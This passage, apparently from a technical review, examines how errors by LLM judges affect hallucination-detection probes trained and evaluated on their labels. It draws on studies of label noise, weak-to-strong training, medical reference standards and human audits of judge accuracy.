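| False-pass rate (β) | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| True claims flagged | 79 of 500 | 360 of 900 |
| Hallucinated claims flagged | 100 of 500 | 95 of 100 |
| **Target of training** | **0.18** | **0.46** |

The popular beliefs are five times as likely to be false, but the probe learns to give the obscure claims higher scores. More labels would only bring its scores closer to these wrong targets. The judge's overall accuracy could still look good if such claims were a small part of a dataset.

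In both groups, α + β is below 1, so the judge's labels are informative within each group, but the ranking between groups can still reverse. With the other numbers unchanged, it reverses once the judge passes more than about 25% of the misconceptions, so the false-pass rate doesn't need to be as high as 0.8.

Claim-dependent errors can also be harmless. Suppose half of the claims in a borderline group are false, and the judge mislabels true and false claims at the same rate of 0.3. The probe's target is then 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the true probability. The ranking suffers when the judge makes more errors in one direction than the other on a recognisable type of claim.

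Real judges often make one kind of error much more than the other. In the comparison of prompts by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4's errors amounted to a false-flag rate of about 0.76 and a false-pass rate of 0.01 under the strict prompt, and to about 0.15 and 0.12 under the prompt about factual correctness. The same judge, labelling the same answers, would therefore give a probe very different training targets depending on the prompt. A probe trained on the strict labels could match them partly by detecting added detail, whether true or false.

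### What happened to a detector trained on judge labels

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* tested the effect of wrong training labels on TRIVIA+, a benchmark it introduces. Three models produced 3,224 answers to questions about accompanying documents. Up to six people labelled each sentence, and an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains anything the document contradicts or does not mention. By this standard, 35% of the answers are hallucinated.

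The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B to detect hallucinated answers, using five versions of the training labels. They tested each detector against the human consensus labels. F1 combines the share of hallucinated answers that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consensus | – | 0.663 | 72.7% |
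| LLM judge | about 25% | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| All dissenting labels from chosen annotators | 15% | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting labels chosen at random | 15% | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Consensus labels flipped at random | 15% | 0.631 | 73.2% |

The study gives the noise level as 15% in all four cases but reports that the judge's labels were only 74.9% accurate. It is also inconsistent about its main result. According to the introduction, claim-dependent noise, as opposed to random noise, significantly hinders detection, but the results section reports no significant difference between the two. The F1 scores support the results section.

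Based on its precision and recall, the judge flagged about 29% of the faithful answers and passed about 18% of the hallucinated ones. If these errors had been random, they would have shrunk the differences between answers to 53% of their true size, compared with 70% for the random flips, and the judge's labels should have done more harm than the flips. Instead, the F1 score was slightly higher with the judge's labels. Perhaps many of the judge's errors fell on borderline answers, as the study suggests for the annotators' errors.

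The differences are too small to support firm conclusions. The test set had 645 answers, probably about 225 of them hallucinated, so chance could easily change F1 by 0.01 or 0.02. The researchers also chose each detector's threshold to maximise F1 on the test answers, which can hide a uniform shift in the scores.

The experiment suggests that a judge's ordinary errors do modest harm. It is weak evidence about shared false beliefs, because the judge could check each answer against the document. The detector also used the text of the answers, not the activations of the models that wrote them. In other tasks, claim-dependent errors have been more harmful. Dawei Zhu and colleagues (2022), cited in the study, found that the language model BERT was robust to random label errors when classifying text but vulnerable to claim-dependent ones.

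### Errors the model repeats

A probe might resist some wrong labels if the activations clearly showed that a claim was false. But this signal seems to be weaker for the errors a model makes most consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled 15 further answers to each question a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first wrong answer. In one example, a model names aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, although magnesium is lighter. The same mistake appears on several websites.

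Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The table shows the AUCs of probes for both kinds of error. Each probe's training set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The last column adds a second probe, which uses the activations of Qwen2.5-14B as it processes the first model's answer, and takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores.

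| Studied model and questions | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent errors, with second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | 0.927 | 0.792 | 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 0.889 | 0.825 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | 0.947 | 0.863 | 0.909 |

A judge's false beliefs are unlikely to explain the drop, because the labels came from comparing the answers with reference answers. Even with good labels, self-consistent errors were harder for the probes to tell from correct answers. If a judge had also labelled some of these errors as true, the activations would have contained less evidence against those labels than they do when other errors are mislabelled.

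Tan and colleagues also measured how many of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors a second model shared. The share ranged from 5.4% for Llama-3.1-70B on trivia to 28.7% for Qwen2.5-14B on science. An error counted as shared only if the second model repeated it in all its samples, so these figures exclude errors that it made only some of the time. Even so, they suggest that a judge from another family may not share most of a model's self-consistent errors.

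This is also why a second model's activations help. On trivia, adding activations from Llama-3.1-70B raised the AUC of the Qwen2.5-7B probe from 0.866 to 0.951. However, this doesn't correct the labels. If the second model gets the same facts wrong as the judge, its activations could even help the combined probe reproduce the judge's mistakes.

Chauhan trained a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3-8B to predict whether answers to trivia questions were correct. The probe reached an AUC of 0.72 on other trivia questions. On 500 questions that nobody can answer, its AUC was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). The model answered most of these 500 questions with confident fabrications.

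Some information remained in earlier layers, where probes reached 0.63 at layer 8 and 0.61 at layer 24. After a correction for testing four layers, only the result at layer 8 was distinguishable from chance. The test also counted an answer as correct if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know", which only 36 of the 500 did, so it measured whether the probe could separate fabrications from admissions of ignorance rather than false claims from true ones. The training labels came from matching answers to known ones, so the failure doesn't show what a judge's mistakes do to a probe. But the judges in the study also did little better than chance on these questions, so neither their labels nor the last layer's activations would help much with them.

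### Can a probe do better than its labels?

One reply to these concerns is that a probe averages over thousands of labels and may learn the general pattern without the individual mistakes. *LEMON* reports that its judge's errors were overwhelmingly false flags and had a mild effect on the token labels used for training. Some errors were technical. For example, in 1.7% of the flagged passages, the judge listed the passage as hallucinated and then wrote that the document supported it, but the software read only the list. Such errors may well average out. But a mild effect on the labels does not show that a probe trained on them ignores errors that lean in one direction.

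Averaging also requires enough examples. In Fujikawa and Sato's experiment with answers of up to 1,024 tokens, only 35 of the training answers by Llama-3.3-70B had the label "hallucinated". A few wrong labels could noticeably affect a detector trained on so few examples.

Research on weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, supports the reply. Burns and colleagues (2024) found that the stronger model can become more accurate than the weaker one. They suggested that the labels bring out knowledge the stronger model already has.

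*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The weak models had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the strong ones 7 to 9 billion. The weak supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, and the strong models were right 75.1% of the time before training. The strong models reached 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels and 86.3% after training on the true labels.

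The strong model trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 71.9% of the test questions that the supervisor got wrong but the strong model trained on true labels got right, so it did not simply copy the supervisor's mistakes. The gains were smaller when the supervisor and the strong model were more alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

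A probe is therefore most likely to average out a judge's error when the studied model internally represents the fact that the judge gets wrong. If the judge flags a true claim that the studied model represents well, the activations may resemble those for other true claims, most of which are labeled correctly. Averaging doesn't correct the error when both models have the same fact wrong, because the studied model represents the false claim as true and the judge also labels it true.

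The comparison is imperfect because the weak-to-strong experiments trained whole models, whereas a linear probe only adjusts one weight per activation. A probe cannot memorise many individual errors, which helps against random noise, but it may still learn a systematic error, since that may need only one direction in the activations. In most probe studies, the judge is also stronger than the studied model. An exception is *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), which trains probes on labels from Mistral-7B. Its judge receives the source text and a correct answer. The paper suggests that the judge can be as capable as the studied model, or even a smaller model specialised in checking answers.

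### Why probes transfer between models

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of five models and tested each probe on text generated by the other four. The AUCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own text. They conclude that the probes mostly capture "model-agnostic features of factuality".

Probes may also transfer well between models because Claude labelled the long answers of all five. If Claude tends to flag very specific claims, for example, each probe can learn to do the same. A probe trained on Llama would then also agree with Claude about Gemma's text. High transfer would be expected whether the probes had learned about the truth, Claude's habits or both.

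Some results favour the first explanation. On TriviaQA, whose questions have known answers, linear probes trained only on long answers did almost as well as probes trained on TriviaQA itself, with AUCs differing by less than 0.05. The main probes also predicted errors in maths problems, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.88, although their training included no maths. Claude's habits in checking names and dates are unlikely to explain this. However, the maths result may reflect the model's uncertainty more than the truth of its answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy, which uses no labels, reached an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.845 for the linear probe.

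Transfer between long and short answers was also uneven. On long answers, probes trained on short ones scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. Obeso and colleagues attribute this gap to differences between the two kinds of text, which is plausible. But the long-answer probes are tested against Claude's labels, so some of the gap could exist because only they had learned to repeat Claude's mistakes.

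Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, and all probes did better on text by smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model states true facts that a smaller one doesn't know, so a probe on the smaller model cannot recognise them as true. If so, the probes use the knowledge of the model they are attached to, not just superficial features of the text. However, Obeso and colleagues caution that LoRA probes on larger models also have more trainable parameters. Together, these results make it likely that the probes learn something about correctness, but they do not rule out that the probes have also learned Claude's habits.

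### What a "hallucination direction" represents

The weights w of a linear probe define a direction in the studied model's activations. When a judge supplies the labels, w also includes anything in the activations that predicts the judge's mistakes, so this direction is not purely the model's representation of hallucination.

Suppose a model's activations encode its uncertainty and how specific its claim is, but only uncertainty is related to whether the claim is true. The judge distrusts specific claims, as Obeso and colleagues instructed Claude to do in their prompt, so it flags true claims as hallucinations more often when they are specific. The two features divide the claims into four groups of equal size, and the numbers in this example are made up.

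| Group | Hallucinated | α | β | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, general | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Uncertain, general | 60% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58% |
| Certain, specific | 10% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Uncertain, specific | 60% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 70% |

A linear probe trained on the true labels gives uncertainty a weight of 2.60 and specificity a weight of zero. A probe trained on the judge's labels gives them weights of 1.42 and 0.89. If the two features are at right angles in the activations and have the same scale, the second probe's direction is 32 degrees from the first's.

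Changing the model's activations along this direction would change both features. If the model then hallucinated less, that could be because it wrote fewer specific claims. A successful intervention would show that the direction affects the model's behaviour, but not that it represents truth. The same problem arises with features for familiar subjects.

A probe can learn to follow a label that only sometimes matches the truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) trained probes to distinguish likely text from unlikely text. The probes accurately separated true from false statements about translations from Spanish, where likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95. On datasets where true statements tended to be less likely, the same probes did worse than chance. A researcher who had tested them only on the translations could have concluded that they detected truth.

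*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme version of this problem. When a model follows its instructions in every training example and the instructed answer is always true, a probe can't learn whether to track the truth or the instructed answer. It would need examples where the two differ. Judge labels differ from the truth only where the judge is wrong, and on those examples the training objective rewards the probe for matching the judge.

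Even correct labels may not lead to a single direction for truth, so a probe may fail to transfer for reasons other than a judge's mistakes. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found that its accuracy was close to chance on some other datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports better transfer for Llama-3.3-70B, where probes trained on any of five types of true and false statements worked well on the other four. But a probe trained on one form of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on those statements, meaning it mostly ranked false statements above true ones. The study notes that poor transfer does not prove that no general direction exists.

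### Whom does the probe follow?

On most claims, a probe that follows the judge and a probe that follows the truth give similar scores. They differ on the claims that the judge gets wrong. To tell them apart, researchers could have people label a fresh set of claims and then calculate two AUCs:

- **Among claims the judge accepted,** how often does the probe score a hallucinated claim above a true one?
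- **Among claims the judge flagged,** how often does the probe score a hallucinated claim above a true one?

The judge gave every claim within each comparison the same label, so a probe that had learned only the judge's verdicts would score about 0.5 on both. If the judge's errors were random, both values would equal the probe's overall AUC against the human labels. A value below 0.5 among the accepted claims would mean that the probe tends to score the hallucinations the judge missed as more trustworthy than true claims, which could happen with popular misconceptions.

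A low value could mean that the wrong labels caused the problem or that the missed hallucinations are harder to detect. Tan and colleagues' results show that the latter can happen even with good labels. The researchers should therefore train a second probe on human labels for the same training claims. If the second probe recognises the missed hallucinations and the first does not, the judge's labels caused the low value. If both fail, the activations probably don't contain the information in a form that a linear probe can use.

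The main difficulty is getting enough human labels. If 200 of 1,000 claims were hallucinations and the judge's false-pass rate were 0.194, the judge would miss only about 39. Splitting those by whether the judge would make the same false claim closed-book would leave even fewer in each group.

A version of this experiment that uses questions with known answers would require little human labelling. Researchers could label the same short answers twice, once by comparing them with the known answers and once with a closed-book judge. They could then train a probe on each set of labels and compare the probes on new answers that the judge mislabels. However, a closed-book judge makes different mistakes from one with web search, and results on short answers may not hold for long ones.

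## Can a probe's score be trusted when the same judge labels the test?

Researchers who train a probe on a judge's labels often test it on labels from the same judge. Fujikawa and Sato did this with GPT-5 mini, and they acknowledge that their AUCs measure agreement with automatic labels and that a probe could learn the judge's idiosyncrasies. The score may be too low or too high, depending largely on whether the probe and the judge miss the same claims.

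Suppose a test contains 300 hallucinated claims. The judge flags 240 of them, the probe flags 210, and neither flags a true claim. The probe's recall, the share of hallucinated claims it flags, is 70%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 100%. But a researcher who has only the judge's labels counts only 240 hallucinated claims.

If the probe's misses are independent of the judge's, the probe flags 70% of the 240 claims that the judge flagged (168) and 70% of the 60 that the judge passed (42). Its measured recall is 168/240, or 70%, which is correct. But the other 42 flags look like false alarms, so its measured precision is only 168/210, or 80%. If the probe instead misses all 60 claims that the judge passed, its 210 flags are all among the judge's 240, so its measured recall is 210/240, or 87.5%, and its measured precision is 100%.

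The table adds two other cases, and an AUC that assumes the test also contains 700 true claims.

| Flagged by the probe among the 60 claims the judge passed | Measured recall | Measured precision | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62.5% | 71% | 0.77 |
| 42 (independent misses) | 70% | 80% | 0.82 |
| 32 | 74% | 85% | 0.85 |
| 0 (shared misses) | 87.5% | 100% | 0.94 |
| **True values** | **70%** | **100%** | **0.85** |

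The probe is equally good in every row. Independent errors can therefore make a detector look worse than it is, and shared errors can make it look better. The probe in the first row gets the lowest score, even though it would be the most useful to combine with the judge because it catches everything the judge missed. In the third row, the two biases cancel out, so the AUC happens to be right.

Unlike in this example, the errors Claude missed in the test by Obeso and colleagues drop out instead of counting as true claims. When Claude missed a planted error, it had not marked the passage as an entity at all, and the AUC covers only marked entities. If the 60 missed claims dropped out of the example, the downward bias from independent misses would disappear, leaving recall and precision correct, but shared misses would still inflate recall to 87.5%.

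### How label errors change the AUC

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives how label errors affect the AUC. The paper studies methods that estimate a model's uncertainty, but its proof applies to any detector that gives scores.

Let P be the share of the judge's accepted claims that are true, N the share of its flagged claims that are hallucinated, and A the detector's true AUC. The measured AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random flagged claim as more likely to be hallucinated than a random accepted one.

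- With probability PN, both labels are right. The detector's ranking then matches the labels with probability A.
- With probability (1 − P)(1 − N), both labels are wrong. The ranking then matches the labels with probability 1 − A.
- Otherwise, both claims are true or both are hallucinated. If the judge's errors are independent of the detector's scores, the ranking matches the labels half of the time.

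Adding these up and simplifying gives

measured AUC = 0.5 + (P + N − 1)(A − 0.5).

Let P be the share of claims the judge labels correct that really are correct, and N the share it labels hallucinated that really are hallucinated. If P + N is above 1, independent errors pull every detector's AUC toward 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of detectors stays the same. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are hallucinated, and the judge mislabels 10% of the correct claims (α = 0.10) and 20% of the hallucinated ones (β = 0.20). Then P = 0.947 and N = 0.667, so a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 has a measured AUC of 0.75, and one with a true AUC of 0.80 has a measured AUC of 0.68. Santilli and colleagues call the measured AUC "noisy but unbiased" in their main text, but their derivation shows a bias toward 0.5.

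The formula also allows a rough check of published results. If Claude's error rates on the planted errors (α = 0.158 and β = 0.194) also applied to the long answers, and its errors were independent of the probe's scores, P + N − 1 could not exceed about 0.65 for any share of hallucinations. Even a perfect probe would then have a measured AUC of at most 0.82. The LoRA probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.90, which is above that limit.

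This doesn't prove that the probe and Claude share errors. Overlooked claims drop out, so β among the marked entities may be close to zero. A perfect probe could then reach an AUC of 0.90 if at least 39% of the marked entities were hallucinated. If half of them were, the LoRA probe's true AUC would have to be about 0.97. That seems too good for a probe of this kind, so either Claude flags fewer true claims in these answers than in the planted test, or the probe has learned to give high scores to some of the true claims that Claude flags.

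In the second part of their proof, Santilli and colleagues let the judge's errors depend on the detector's scores. Suppose a detector gives low scores to the hallucinations that the judge accepts and high scores to the true claims that it flags. The detector then matches the labels more often than the formula predicts. Santilli and colleagues prove only that the measured AUC exceeds the value for independent errors, which is below the true AUC, so their conclusion that it must exceed the true AUC is slightly too strong. A weak correlation may raise the measured AUC no higher than the true AUC, as in the third row of the table.

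The main conclusion doesn't depend on this point. The bias is larger for some detectors than for others, so a worse detector can score higher than a better one.

### Answer length as a shared bias

Santilli and colleagues then looked for such a bias in common tests of short answers. One widely used detector multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers appear more uncertain. ROUGE-L, a widely used way to label answers, compares the words in an answer and their order with those in a reference answer, and its usual version gives lower scores to answers with extra words. A long but correct answer can therefore get both a high uncertainty score and the label "wrong", so the detector appears to have caught an error.

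*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested eight detectors on four models and four question sets, and found that the detectors' ranking changed with the labelling method. Answer length alone did about as well as some real detectors when the labels came from word-overlap measures, but ranked last when they came from LLM judges. The paper also cites Janiak and colleagues, who similarly found that simple length-based rules can rival complex detectors when ROUGE supplies the labels.

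Two of the detectors were probes, one trained on ROUGE-L labels and the other on labels from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The table shows how strongly their scores correlated with length and with each set of labels, ignoring the sign.

| | Probe trained on ROUGE-L labels | Probe trained on the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| ROUGE-L labels | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The judge's labels | 0.1 | 0.4 |

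Each probe agreed best with the method that had labelled its training data. The first probe had apparently learned to detect long answers, but a researcher who tested both only on ROUGE-L labels would probably have preferred it.

LLM judges were among the least length-biased measures, and Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts did not correlate with length. On 450 answers, it agreed with each of four human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.80 to 0.85) about as closely as the annotators agreed with one another. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend judges over the older measures.

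This is good evidence for judges that have a reference answer, but weaker evidence for judges of long answers, where there is no reference answer. The annotators compared each answer with the same reference as the judge and were told to ignore their own knowledge, so the comparison could not reveal a false belief. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judge against people before using it on a new task, and warn that a detector's score could be inflated if the same language model is both the judge and part of the detector.

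A judge's prompt can also bring back a bias against long answers. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from answers that a judge had graded under the strict prompt, the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A detector that gives high scores to detailed answers would do well on such labels, whether or not the details were false.

Length is easy to measure, but other sources of shared bias are harder to find. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words may be one, because rare words can make a model less certain and a wrong label more likely. In the pipelines with web search, how obscure a subject is could have the same effect, because both the probe's scores and the judge's false flags may depend on it.

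### A detector that resembles the judge

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* tested how much a judge's labels can distort the scores of real detectors. The researchers scored the same detectors on the TRIVIA+ benchmark against human labels and against an LLM's labels, which were 74.9% accurate.

| Detector | F1, LLM labels | F1, human labels | Accuracy, LLM labels | Accuracy, human labels |
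|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with three examples (few-shot) | 0.929 | 0.692 | 93.0% | 73.8% |
| LLM with an optimised prompt | 0.912 | 0.670 | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude | 0.763 | 0.675 | 74.7% | 75.7% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.708 | 0.663 | 68.5% | 72.7% |

SelfCheckGPT samples several answers from a model and checks whether they are consistent. The four detectors performed almost equally well on the human labels, but the few-shot detector scored 0.22 higher than the fine-tuned one on the LLM labels.

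The gap is largest for the few-shot detector because it is nearly a copy of the labeller. It uses the prompt that produced the LLM labels, plus three examples that the original prompt had got wrong. The same model appears to have produced those labels without the examples. If so, the accuracy of 93.0% mainly means that adding the examples changed 7% of the verdicts.

In the published figures, the LLM labels were wrong on 25% of the answers and the few-shot detector on 26%, but they disagreed on only 7%, so both must have been wrong on about 22%. If their errors had been independent given the true label, both would have been wrong on only about 7%, and the detector's F1 on the LLM labels would have been about 0.62 instead of 0.929.

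The fine-tuned detector is a different model, trained on human labels, so it had less opportunity to make the same mistakes. Its F1 was still higher on the LLM labels, but its accuracy was lower. F1 was higher partly because the LLM labeled about 47% of the answers as hallucinated, compared with 35% for the human labels, and F1 tends to rise with the share of hallucinations. A detector that flagged every answer would get an F1 of 0.64 on the LLM labels and 0.52 on the human ones. The rise from 0.663 to 0.708 is therefore poor evidence of shared errors.

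The researchers also flipped 15% of the human test labels at random. This lowered the few-shot detector's F1 from 0.692 to 0.613, as expected if independent label errors make a detector look worse than it is.

A probe trained on a judge's labels probably falls between these detectors, because it has learned from the judge's mistakes, unlike the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, but isn't a copy of the judge. The experiment changed either the training labels or the test labels, never both, so it doesn't show how much a probe's score rises when the same judge labels the training data and the test.

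The task also differs from fact-checking. TRIVIA+ concerns faithfulness to a document, so the shared errors were probably misreadings of the document or of the definition of hallucination, not false beliefs about the world.

### What medical testing found

Medical researchers have long had the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect reference standard, an established test treated as the truth. They measure sensitivity, or recall, which is the share of ill people a test detects, and specificity, which is the share of healthy people it clears.

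*Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test accuracy* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) shows that a new test that tends to make the same errors as the reference can look either better or worse than it is, contrary to the belief that it always looks better. The direction of the bias depends partly on how common the disease is. In one example, both tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and their errors have a moderate positive dependence. The new test's sensitivity then looks too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse is true of its specificity.

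If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, for instance, measured sensitivity is 69% when 10% of people are ill and 84% when half are. When the disease is rare, most people labelled ill by the reference test are healthy. The new test correctly classifies many of them as healthy, but each of these results counts as a missed case. Similarly, a judge that flags many true claims could understate a probe's recall on a model that rarely hallucinates and overstate it on a model that often does, even if neither the probe's accuracy nor the judge's differed between the two models.

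Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) give an example similar to the count of 300 claims in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. In their example, blood culture never gives a false alarm but misses half of all typhoid cases. A new test detects 80% of cases and correctly gives a negative result for 90% of healthy people, in a setting where 20% of patients have typhoid. If the two tests' misses are independent, the new test's sensitivity is correctly measured at 80%. If they have a correlation of 0.4 among people with typhoid, it is measured at 96%. Measured specificity is too low in both cases, at 82% and 84%, because real cases that the new test finds but culture misses are counted as false alarms.

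Shared errors can also bias a comparison between two detectors. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference often had little effect on the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests. The bias was strong only if one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. A comparison between a probe trained on Claude's labels and semantic entropy, which uses no labels, could meet that condition.

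Obeso and colleagues' results on TriviaQA provide a partial check, because its labels come from comparing answers with known ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, the LoRA probe's lead over semantic entropy was 0.19 on LongFact and 0.17 on TriviaQA, so most of its lead on LongFact is probably real. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lead was 0.17 on LongFact but only 0.05 on TriviaQA. Claude's labels may have inflated the LongFact figure, but semantic entropy may also work better on short answers.

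Standard statistical corrections are unlikely to solve the problem. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several methods that adjust for a reference's known error rates. All performed poorly when the new test's errors depended on the reference's, because the methods assume the errors are independent. A researcher therefore can't correct a probe's score using the judge's error rates alone, and also needs to know how often the probe and the judge err together.

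### Relabelling the test with another Claude model

Obeso and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the choice of judge. They had Claude Opus 4, a more capable model than Claude Sonnet 4, label 224 of Llama-3.1-8B's test-set answers, and scored two probes against both sets of labels.

| Probe | AUC, Sonnet 4 labels | AUC, Opus 4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| On Llama-3.1-8B | 0.910 | 0.923 |
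| On Llama-3.3-70B | 0.933 | 0.941 |

Obeso and colleagues conclude that the labels are not overly sensitive to the choice of annotator. They suggest that Opus may judge better or use search better. This would fit the formula for independent errors, in which a more accurate judge pulls the AUC less toward 0.5. But the differences are small for a sample of 224 answers, and the two judges may have marked different entities.

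The check provides some evidence that the probes didn't mainly learn mistakes that only Sonnet makes, since their AUCs should then have fallen on Opus's labels. It can't rule out that they learned mistakes both judges make, because that would raise the AUC on both sets of labels.

In the example with 300 hallucinated claims, suppose the probe again misses all 60 claims that the first judge passed. A second judge flags 240 claims, including 235 that the first judge flagged. The probe's measured recall is 87.5% with the first judge and about 86% with the second. These results agree closely, but both are well above the true recall of 70%.

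Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 could make the same mistakes for several reasons. Anthropic trained both, and Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the later Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were the most strongly coupled pair they tested. If Opus used the same prompt and search tool as Sonnet, it was also told to be sceptical of obscure claims and could find the same false pages. If the researchers again counted "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, both judges would flag true claims that are hard to confirm.

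*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for dental disease on X-rays, distinguishes between independent and accurate references. A reference is independent if someone determined it without access to the data being tested, and accurate if it is close to the truth. A 3D scan that a dentist reads without seeing the X-ray is independent of it, but still misses about 10% of cases. Opus may well be more accurate than Sonnet, but that would not make its errors independent of Sonnet's, or of the errors a probe has learned from Sonnet.

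A judge from another company, with a different prompt and search engine, would be a stronger check. A large fall in the AUC could mean that the probe had learned to reproduce the first judge's errors, or that the second judge was less accurate. A stable AUC would not rule out factual errors that models from different companies share.

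## What have human audits of judge labels found?

Human auditors were not trained on the same text as the judge, so they can find mistakes that a second language model might repeat. Researchers have rarely used human audits for long answers that a judge labelled using web search. The larger audits cover short answers, and the judge usually saw the correct answer, so it had less opportunity to share the studied model's mistakes.

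### Fifty spans from long answers

Obeso and colleagues drew a random sample of 50 spans that Claude had labelled. Without seeing Claude's labels, a person searched the web for evidence about each span and reached the same verdict as Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate is wide, from about 72% to 92%.

The study doesn't report how many of the eight disagreements were false passes and how many were false flags, although the two affect a probe differently. The sample contained only spans that Claude had picked out, so it could not reveal hallucinations that Claude had missed.

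The test with planted errors could reveal these. It used Wikipedia content rewritten as conversational text so that Claude could not rely on having memorised the original. The text contained subtle errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes. Claude caught 729 of the 904 errors and flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details it labelled. Some of those flags were correct if the rewriting accidentally introduced other errors, but Obeso and colleagues say they did not observe this.

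The two tests are roughly consistent. In the second test, Claude rejected every planted error that it labelled, which suggests that nearly all its errors on labelled spans are false flags. If the same were true of the 50 spans and half were hallucinated, the person should have agreed with about 92% of the labels. That figure would fall toward 84% as the share of true spans rose. The observed 84% agreement could therefore mean that most of the spans were true, that Claude makes more mistakes on natural text, or that the person made some of the mistakes.

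### Judges that already had the answer

Fujikawa and Sato could not label enough of their own models' answers by hand, so they tested their judge, GPT-5 mini, on TruthfulQA, whose answers people have already marked correct or incorrect. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and agreed with 95.3% of 1,853 human labels. It accepted 4 of 873 incorrect answers and rejected 83 of 980 correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete.

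The researchers started with 2,000 answers and dropped the 147 that the judge first rejected and then accepted in a second check. If all 147 were correct, the judge's first verdicts were right on only 88% of the full sample. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also reports that TruthfulQA contains wrong reference answers and that models have seen it in training, so GPT-5 mini may have recognised some of the answers.

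Fujikawa and Sato caution that this result doesn't establish the accuracy of their LongFact labels, which GPT-5 mini produced without reference answers. In their data on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, GPT-5 mini rejected about 3,200 of Llama-3.3-70B's test answers after comparing them with the references. When it judged the same answers from memory, it accepted 43% of them. Some of these acceptances may be right, because a SQuAD question can have several correct answers when the reader doesn't have the original passage. Even so, an audit of labels made with references is weak evidence about the accuracy of labels made without them.

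*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) gave the judge even more help. It asked 17 models for code that cannot exist, such as code that uses an invented software package. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses with a note on why each request was impossible. On the 138 responses compared with human labels, the judge caught 42 of 45 hallucinations, labelled the other three as refusals, and wrongly flagged 5 of 52 correct answers.

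The note probably explains much of this accuracy. One invented JavaScript package misled 16 of the 17 models, and a judge without the note could have made the same mistake. Even MiniMax-M3, the model that hallucinated least, described another nonexistent package as a Microsoft product. The audit is good evidence that Claude can recognise a hallucination when it has the facts, but it doesn't test whether Claude would have known or found them without the note.

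### One set of answers, two definitions

Valjakka and colleagues conducted the most detailed of these audits. They took about 100 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, the last of which requires combining several facts. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One person labelled all the answers and found 401 hallucinated. Seven judges then labelled the same answers, with access to the reference answers.

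Each judge used both the strict and factual definitions of hallucination. The strict definition covers any detail that the reference does not support, while the factual one covers only contradictions of the reference and specific false details. For example, if the question asks for the colour of a clear sky and the reference is "blue", the answer "blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is hallucinated under the strict definition but not under the factual one. If the question asks for the capital of France, "Paris, founded in 1887" is hallucinated under both because the date is false.

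The person used the factual definition. The table shows each judge's error rates against that person's labels, calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | False flags (α), strict prompt | False passes (β), strict prompt | False flags (α), factual prompt | False passes (β), factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 1% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 51% | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34% | 12% | 13% | 22% |
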